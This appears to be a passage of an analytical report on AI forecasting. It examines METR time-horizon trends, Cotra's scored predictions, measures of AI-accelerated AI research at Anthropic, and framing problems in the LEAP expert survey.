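| One year | October 2031 | February 2029 |
| Three years | September 2032 | August 2029 |

Cutting the requirement from three years to one brings the date forward by only 6 to 11 months. The doubling time matters more, shifting the date by over two and a half years under the one-year requirement. The small effect of changing the requirement is reassuring only if the right requirement is between one and three years. If two weeks is enough, the faster trend reaches it around October 2027, and if no horizon is enough, extending the trend will never give the right date.

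### Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, instead predicted specific achievements. In January 2026 Cotra also forecast that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this forecast already looked much too low by early March, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the work-week figure is right, the horizon reached Cotra's 80th percentile by November.

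The other ten predictions came in pairs. In each of five areas, Cotra named one thing that AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with a 20% chance. On the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra scored them as of 13 August:

| Area | 80% prediction | Result | 20% prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
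| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from a paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a game better than, or as good as, one of two admired titles | Not met |
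| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions should come true by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August, three had been met or probably met, or four counting the mathematics paper. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but ten predictions are too few to say much about the overall pace, and the differences between areas are more informative.

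In mathematics, several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that a computer could check. Cotra at first counted the paper as done, until several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write one. Cotra then called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because the prediction was mainly about the mathematics.

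The wedding is the closest of the ten to what the questions are meant to measure. It involves months of negotiation with caterers and photographers, guests who change their minds, questions of taste, and a day that can't be repeated. Cotra was certain that AI hadn't yet planned a wedding, because people would pay for the service and news of the first one would have spread. Cotra expects AI agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter a great deal in a project of that size.

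The birthday party prediction is harder to score. AI agents seem able to do each part, such as sending invitations, tracking replies and ordering food, but Cotra found no documented case of one doing all of it. Of two AI models that helped with the scoring, one rated it likely that an agent had done so without anyone publishing it, and the other rated it unlikely. Cotra leaned toward the second view but added that an agent might manage it if someone spent more on the setup than a child's party is worth. A prediction like this may go unmet only because nobody tried, as with the Turing test in the Metaculus questions, which has not been staged.

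### Tasks that are easy to specify

In a footnote, Cotra gives a reason to expect forecasts like these to look too cautious. Cotra chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and easily specified tasks are also easier for AI. If so, AI will progress faster on the milestones than on work in general.

The likely mechanism is training. A developer who can check answers automatically can use reinforcement learning, letting a model practice millions of times and rewarding its successes. This works well for coding and mathematics but is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where the result may not be clear for a year. By February 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months but have very detailed specifications.

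Writers of forecasting questions need clear results, as AI developers do in training. The clearer a question's criteria, the more likely it is that someone can train an AI to meet them. Forecasts based on clear criteria therefore tend to give too early a date for the ability the question is meant to measure, in addition to any error from parts of that ability the criteria leave out.

Recent tests on real work support the point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

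But there are many exceptions. Winning at Slay the Spire 2 is as easy to specify as anything on Cotra's list, but AI was still far from matching a top player's results. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* have explicit checkpoints, and GPT-5.5 failed most of them. Robots struggle to assemble an IKEA dressing table, though anyone can see whether it has been put together properly. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models, even though code is relatively easy to test automatically.

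It therefore helps if a task is easy to specify, but an AI also needs to be able to practice it often and with few resources, and the task has to suit what the AI can already do. Planning a wedding is fairly easy to specify, with a budget, a guest list and a date, but it is hard because each attempt takes months and depends on dozens of other people.

A planner can try to correct for the bias by estimating how far unclear work lags behind clear work. At OpenAI, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of slightly under three hours, compared with 40 hours on METR's tasks. The gap is nearly four doublings, or a little over a year at the recent pace of doubling and about two years at the older pace.

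This correction works only if both kinds of work improve at the same rate. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other domains, starting from different horizons, which would make the lag roughly constant. But METR could score the tasks in those domains. For work that is hard to score, the best evidence so far is the improvement in designing evaluations over the past year, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

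## Questions about automated AI research

AI companies already use AI to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. Strategists want to know how much this speeds up AI progress, and whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. If the pace of progress doubled once and stayed there, governments would have half as long to prepare for each new generation of systems, but if it kept compounding, they might have only months.

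Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Any link can be weak. For example, researchers with unlimited coding help might still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

Forecasters have used at least five proxies for automated AI research. From least to most direct, they are scores on coding benchmarks, the share of code that AI writes, the productivity uplift from AI, milestones at which a company would prefer AI to its own staff, and the pace of AI progress.

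### A coding benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed its LEAP panel about AI research between 20 November and 20 December 2025. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says the aim was to elicit forecasts about AI improving AI. One question asked what accuracy the best model would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter.

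The experts' forecast was off by only about three problems. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that the hard set had just 15. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%.

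The forecast was still bad, since FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks in an earlier FRI study, so planners have reason to suspect that such forecasts are too low. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

But the result is weak evidence about AI research. A programming problem comes with a precise statement and an answer that a computer can check, while a researcher has to decide which experiments to run with limited computing time and what a surprising result means. A model could solve all 15 problems without speeding up research, and an assistant that reliably runs routine experiments could speed up research a lot without scoring any higher on contest problems.

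The other questions FRI highlighted were even less direct measures of automated AI research. They covered entry-level hiring at technology companies, AI companies' value per employee, data center capacity, and the year when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. A stock market bubble could change several of those answers without any change in how researchers work.

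### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic says that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and that a typical engineer there merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

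Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI would be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI takes over all of it and does it instantly. AI's share is then 100%, but the researcher's other work still takes 60% of the week, so the uplift is only 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times. The share also can't exceed 100%, and a rise from 80% to 95% over the next few years would give a planner almost no evidence of whether AI has started to choose the experiments.

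### Uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. The most careful attempt to measure it is an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Ten of the developers had taken part in an earlier METR study, and they took 18% less time with AI. The 47 new developers took 4% less. As uplift, that is

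1/(1 − 0.18) ≈ 1.2 and 1/(1 − 0.04) ≈ 1.04.

Both confidence intervals include zero. In the earlier study, which used AI tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR calls the new data an unreliable signal because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were dropping out of the study. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

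The measured uplift can depend heavily on which tasks the developer submits. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each need ten hours without AI. If AI does five of them ten times faster and makes no difference to the other five, the total falls from 100 hours to 55, an uplift of 1.8. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI makes no difference, the measured uplift is 1.

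METR therefore thinks the true figure is probably higher. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more helpful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. Developers who run several AI agents at once also can't easily say how long each task took.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of coding uplift, a geometric mean of 4, in an internal April 2026 survey cited by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Self-reports may well err in the opposite direction from METR's experiment. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

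Both numbers could be about right. One is for open-source developers using the tools of late 2025, and the other is for staff at an AI company who had early access to a stronger model. Both cover only software work, which is one part of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the uplift for all AI research labor at 1.7 in a private estimate that Lifland and colleagues report.

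### A simple model of when coding is automated

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used uplift to forecast its Automated Coder milestone. The simplest version of the method assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The quantity (uplift − 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19:

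5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months.

Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

The 5-month doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain (uplift − 1) therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The newest model in that period was unusually good, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, but the starting point is too high.

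| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Using the low end of METR's experiment instead of Anthropic's survey moves the date by more than two and a half years, but raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months. This small effect is one reason the project now prefers uplift to time horizons, for which nobody knows the right target.

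### Milestones defined by a preference

The Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones both depend on whether a leading AI company would prefer AI to human staff. In a footnote on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a third version, "parity", as the point when the leading company would do better to fire all its human technical staff than to get rid of its AI agents.

Such milestones are closer to the construct than uplift in coding because they can cover a whole job, including the parts that nobody knows how to test. But a company can reach one while it still depends heavily on people. Suppose its engineers would produce 1 unit of software a day without AI, AI would produce 3 without the engineers, and together they produce 20. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, even though firing the engineers would cut its output by 85%.

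Cotra originally forecast a stricter milestone, at which firing all the humans would slow the company down by 25% or less. The company in the example would be far from meeting it. Cotra expects the two milestones to arrive at similar times. This is plausible if AI's remaining weaknesses disappear quickly once it reaches the less strict milestone, but it doesn't follow from the definitions.

No company will fire its engineers to test whether these milestones have been reached, so any date for them will be a judgment. In August the three AI Futures authors gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. All three use the same definition and model, so almost all of their disagreement is about how AI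 development will go rather than what counts as an Automated Coder.

It is harder to tell how much wording matters when the forecasts also have different authors. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave a little under 30% for full automation of AI research by the same date, up from about 15%. Clark's definition requires a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which may be easier to meet than full automation, but it's unclear whether this explains much of the gap.

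### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The pace of progress is the closest proxy because it measures how fast the models improve, rather than how busy or productive people feel. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's design. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

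The published estimate relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are, give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other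 companies' models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this restriction in its one-sentence summary, which reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

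### Was it a jump, a new method or a faster pace?

A one-time jump can look like a faster trend if it comes near the end of the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, suggests that the model may simply have been larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration.

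In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the newer, unreleased internal models rule it out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A combination of a jump and faster growth also remains possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), the data fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

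The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious challenge in a comment on METR's report, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled about a year later. If AI assistance had added a second speed-up, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as the original trend, and they aren't. Perhaps Anthropic just adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and linked it to reasoning models.

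This matters because a new training method can raise the pace once without starting a loop. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed heavily to the pace in late 2025. It believes AI has since become the main cause, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so outsiders can't check whether they answer nostalgebraist's objection.

### How 80% becomes 1.7 times

METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". In their November update, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project turned this into a single factor, estimating that AI is speeding up progress by 1.7 times.

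The percentage applies to the increase over the old pace. With METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9, the increase is 0.9, so the part due to AI gives

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7.

Rounding the total speed-up to 2 puts AI's part at 1.8 by the same method. If the causes multiply instead of adding, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The result therefore depends much more on the inputs than on the formula. A total speed-up of 1.3 would put AI's part at about 1.2, and a total of 3 would put it at 2.4 to 2.6. If AI accounted for only half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its part would be 1.45.

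### Why a doubled pace needs much more than doubled labor

Readers can easily confuse a pace of 2 with an uplift of 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much the two may differ.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose the pace doubles while compute grows as before. All the extra progress then has to come from better methods. If compute used to supply a share *c* of progress, methods must improve faster by a factor of

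(2 − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

This is 2.5 if compute supplied a third and 3 if it supplied half, matching Cotra's rough figure of 2.5–3. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, and making discovery 2 to 3 times faster requires a 4- to 9-fold uplift in labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after months of it the required uplift would be around 10-fold. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

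Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate in informal Slack polls, answered with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and the calculation is also rough. With a labor exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, methods improving 2.5 times as fast would require an uplift of 3.7 rather than 6.25. So the agreement between 10 and 12 is only mildly reassuring.

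The question "AI doubles the speed of AI research" could resolve at very different times depending on what has to double. On Cotra's assumptions, a question about uplift would have resolved yes well before one about pace.

### Does the speed-up feed itself?

None of these proxies measures the second half of the construct, the feedback loop. If the pace of progress doubles and then stays constant, there is no loop. A strong loop should make progress curve upward, but on nostalgebraist's reading of the sparse data, Anthropic's progress has been roughly a straight line since the break.

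Cotra's point about harder ideas weakens that inference. If each improvement takes more work than the last, and the company can't hire people any faster, AI's contribution has to keep growing for the line to stay straight. A straight line could therefore mean either that AI has stopped adding to the speed-up or that it is adding more every month.

Davidson examines each link in the self-feeding loop. Better models have supplied much more research labor than Davidson expected. That labor has sped up progress without faster growth in compute, which counts against economists who thought a shortage of compute would cancel most of the benefit, though a shortage could still slow progress later. Davidson made only a small update on whether more effort yields better models, and thinks the evidence for the loop "could go either way".

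*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic has written a milestone of this type into its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, and the July 2026 version includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, AI development crosses it when:

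1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research;
2. this is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the document it filed for its stock market listing in November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

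The wording supports Cotra because the company only has to expect a doubling and the link to AI only has to be plausible. But one could reasonably disagree. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, while METR compared the recent pace with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, which it says may have been unusually slow. Against a faster baseline, the ratio would be below 1.9. It is also unclear whether AI has to account for the whole doubling, and 1.7 isn't enough if it does.

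The company's August risk report had a similar problem. Its public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

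Benzinga (2026) describes the August comparison as being with the pace of research without AI, whereas the policy uses the historical rate. If ideas are getting harder to find, research without AI might now be slower than it was in 2024. AI could then double the pace relative to no AI and still leave it at less than twice the 2024 rate.

### The nearest measures are the hardest to check

Anyone can look up a score on LiveCodeBench Pro, but estimates of the pace of progress at Anthropic depend on scores for models the public has never seen and on METR's interpretation of evidence it can't publish. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is sensible if the evidence explains how to make AI research faster, but METR acknowledges that readers must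 rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

METR's account of the process shows that access can vary. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions might affect METR's future access to companies.

Suppose a forecasting site asked whether METR will estimate a pace of at least 2.5 at Anthropic by the end of 2027. Forecasters would also have to predict whether Anthropic allows a second assessment, whether it permits METR to publish the number, and which of several equally good analyses METR puts first. A "no" might mean that progress had slowed, or that there was no second assessment. Payment in the missile contract likewise depended on what the Pentagon was willing to confirm.

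A public index avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in Epoch's ordinary index, as nostalgebraist points out, so a question could use that index without the company's help. However, the index would miss unreleased models and reflect each advance only after a product came out. It also couldn't separate the effect of AI assistance from that of a new training method. All such indexes depend on benchmarks that the best models haven't yet mastered, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

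### The AI Futures Project's revised forecast

METR's assessment was the biggest reason the AI Futures authors all moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. In August they had judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027, a scenario some of them had written earlier. In November they estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario.

They used several methods. The one based on "research taste" extends the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose good experiments.

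| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

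The method that gives the earliest date also has the most obvious weakness, because it keeps only runs that were unlikely under the full model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A probability this low may mean that something is wrong with the model, and the authors call their attempt to find the problem highly preliminary. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

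Most of the other methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. But the authors warn that staff may overstate their uplift. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They accept that the modeling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

Greenblatt was surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Still, the five methods in the table are not independent reasons to expect 2027, because they draw heavily on Anthropic's own figures and on METR's reading of them. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the change of pace, or if AI caused much less than 80% of it, several of the dates would move later together.

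## Who settles a question, and what happens when the measure changes

Anthropic and METR would have a large say in resolving a forecasting question about the pace of AI research at Anthropic. Somebody has this role in every question, so careful forecasters try to predict what the resolver will do as well as what AI will do.

### Ways of settling a question

The simplest way to settle a question is to look up a published figure. For example, FRI asked its LEAP panel to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of programming problems. Anyone can check the answer, and nobody has to judge how impressive a system is. But the publisher can revise the figure, stop updating it or leave out the best model.

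A question can also resolve on a developer's statement. Both of Metaculus' AGI questions accept a confident, credible statement from a system's developers that it meets the criteria. They can therefore resolve without anyone staging a Turing test or giving a robot a model car to build, so the lack of an organizer is a smaller obstacle than it appears from the four criteria. However, the company decides whether to make the statement, and it may do so early if it wants investment or stay silent if it fears regulation. A question that required Anthropic to announce that its pace of research had doubled would have stayed open in August 2026, however close its private figures were to a doubling.

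A platform's administrators usually have no stake in the outcome, and they have ruled on many similar questions. But they may know less about the subject than the forecasters, and anyone who loses points will object to a ruling that departs from the text. This encourages literal rulings, such as the one on the North Korean missile contract.

The Metaculus AGI questions also provide for a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses in good faith. The author knows what the question was meant to measure, and the experts can judge technical claims. But nobody who forecast in 2020 could know who the experts would be, and by the time of the vote, the author may have changed their mind about what counts as general intelligence.

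A standing council of experts, appointed before anyone knows the outcome, would avoid that problem, and forecasters could study its earlier rulings. If its members share a blind spot, though, the same mistake will affect every question they settle.

The last method is to ask a large panel for its opinion later. It suits questions that no published figure can answer, such as whether AI progress has been fast. Forecasters then have to predict what the panel will say, and this led to a mistake in one of LEAP's headline results.

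### Why an expected vote share is not a probability

Intersubjective resolution settles a question by a panel's later opinion. LEAP used it in its first survey, in 2025, which described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

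The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, did the same and reported a 28% chance of slow progress.

A forecast of a vote share depends on two things besides the chance of rapid progress:

expected share = P(*R*) × *s*₁ + (1 − P(*R*)) × *s*₀,

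where *R* is rapid progress, *s*₁ is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and *s*₀ is the share that would choose it anyway if progress had been slower. Three imaginary experts with very different beliefs can all answer 23%:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
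|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| B | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only B gives an answer equal to their own probability, because B expects the whole panel to judge correctly. A planner who sees 23% can't tell whether the expert thinks the chance is 10% or 40%.

Two critics, Yarrow Bouchard and a blogger who writes as titotal, pointed out the mistake to FRI. Bouchard compared it to an election forecast. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, but it isn't 55%.

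Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, so the best answer for someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is 51%, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, but if the penalty is the size of the error, it is 100%. According to titotal, LEAP used squared errors, so the formula above gives the best answer, though few panelists are likely to have worked that out during the survey.

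A third quantity is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would have a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if rapid progress happened and a 20% chance if it didn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. A footnote in the LEAP report described this quantity, although the survey had asked for a vote share and the main text gave the chance of rapid progress.

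If FRI's own researchers mixed the three up, some panelists probably did too. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. FRI left a different question, about students' use of AI, out of its analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it. If most panelists ignored the wording and gave their own probability of rapid progress, FRI's original sentence may have described their beliefs quite well, but nobody can now tell whether they did.

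FRI's researchers defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so FRI couldn't score a direct probability but can score a forecast of a vote. Ezra Karger of FRI gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens. That person's forecast of what the others will say is still useful, and FRI can reward them for being right. Karger also thought the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

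The mistake affected one question out of 18, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest. But titotal thought a single number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel, as the example of experts A and C shows. Instead, titotal would prefer that FRI ask scorable questions about the panel and also ask for each panelist's own probability, even though FRI can't score that.

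By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". FRI's 2026 question on AGI avoids the error by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, though panelists still have to predict each other's opinions.

### Was the slow scenario slow?

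Bouchard had a separate complaint, which would apply even if FRI had asked for probabilities. The "slow" scenario for 2030 was already ambitious. In it, AI can:

- handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours;
- review the literature on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student;
- plan and book a family vacation;
- make a three-minute song as good as a major label's;
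- control household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

The survey had no option for less progress than the slow scenario. Bouchard feared that panelists would take that scenario as a natural minimum and shift all their answers toward faster progress.

A LEAP report author replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author also said that extra scenarios would have made a long survey longer, which lowers answer quality.

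The evidence on software so far supports FRI. Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. By March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, although METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work.

The scenarios may still have biased the answers, because even a realistic scenario can act as an anchor. Bouchard pointed out that the only way to find out is to give different people different versions. The answer format can also have a large effect. In a 2023 FRI survey, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. The LEAP author considered this a special problem of very small probabilities,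 but said that LEAP was running its own tests of framing.

Planners can learn little about the likelihood of a stall from the 28% for slow progress, because panelists who expect AI to stall completely and those who expect it to become a capable assistant would both vote "slow".

### When METR changed its tasks

A question that relies on a published measure avoids these problems with panels, but the measure can change. METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes with a stated probability, had three versions between March 2025 and November 2026.

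In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to its original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more went from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those. It also switched to different software for running the tests. When METR tested existing models again, their 50% horizons changed:

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Change |
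|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's gain equals about four months of progress at the long-run pace, and it came from a new set of tasks and a new test setup. A question asking whether any model released by the end of August 2025 had a 50% horizon above three hours would have resolved no under the first version of the measure and yes five months later under the new one.

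METR says the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, so the change for any one model could be noise. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and accepts that this is a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". It considered that acceptable in exchange for a better set of tasks.

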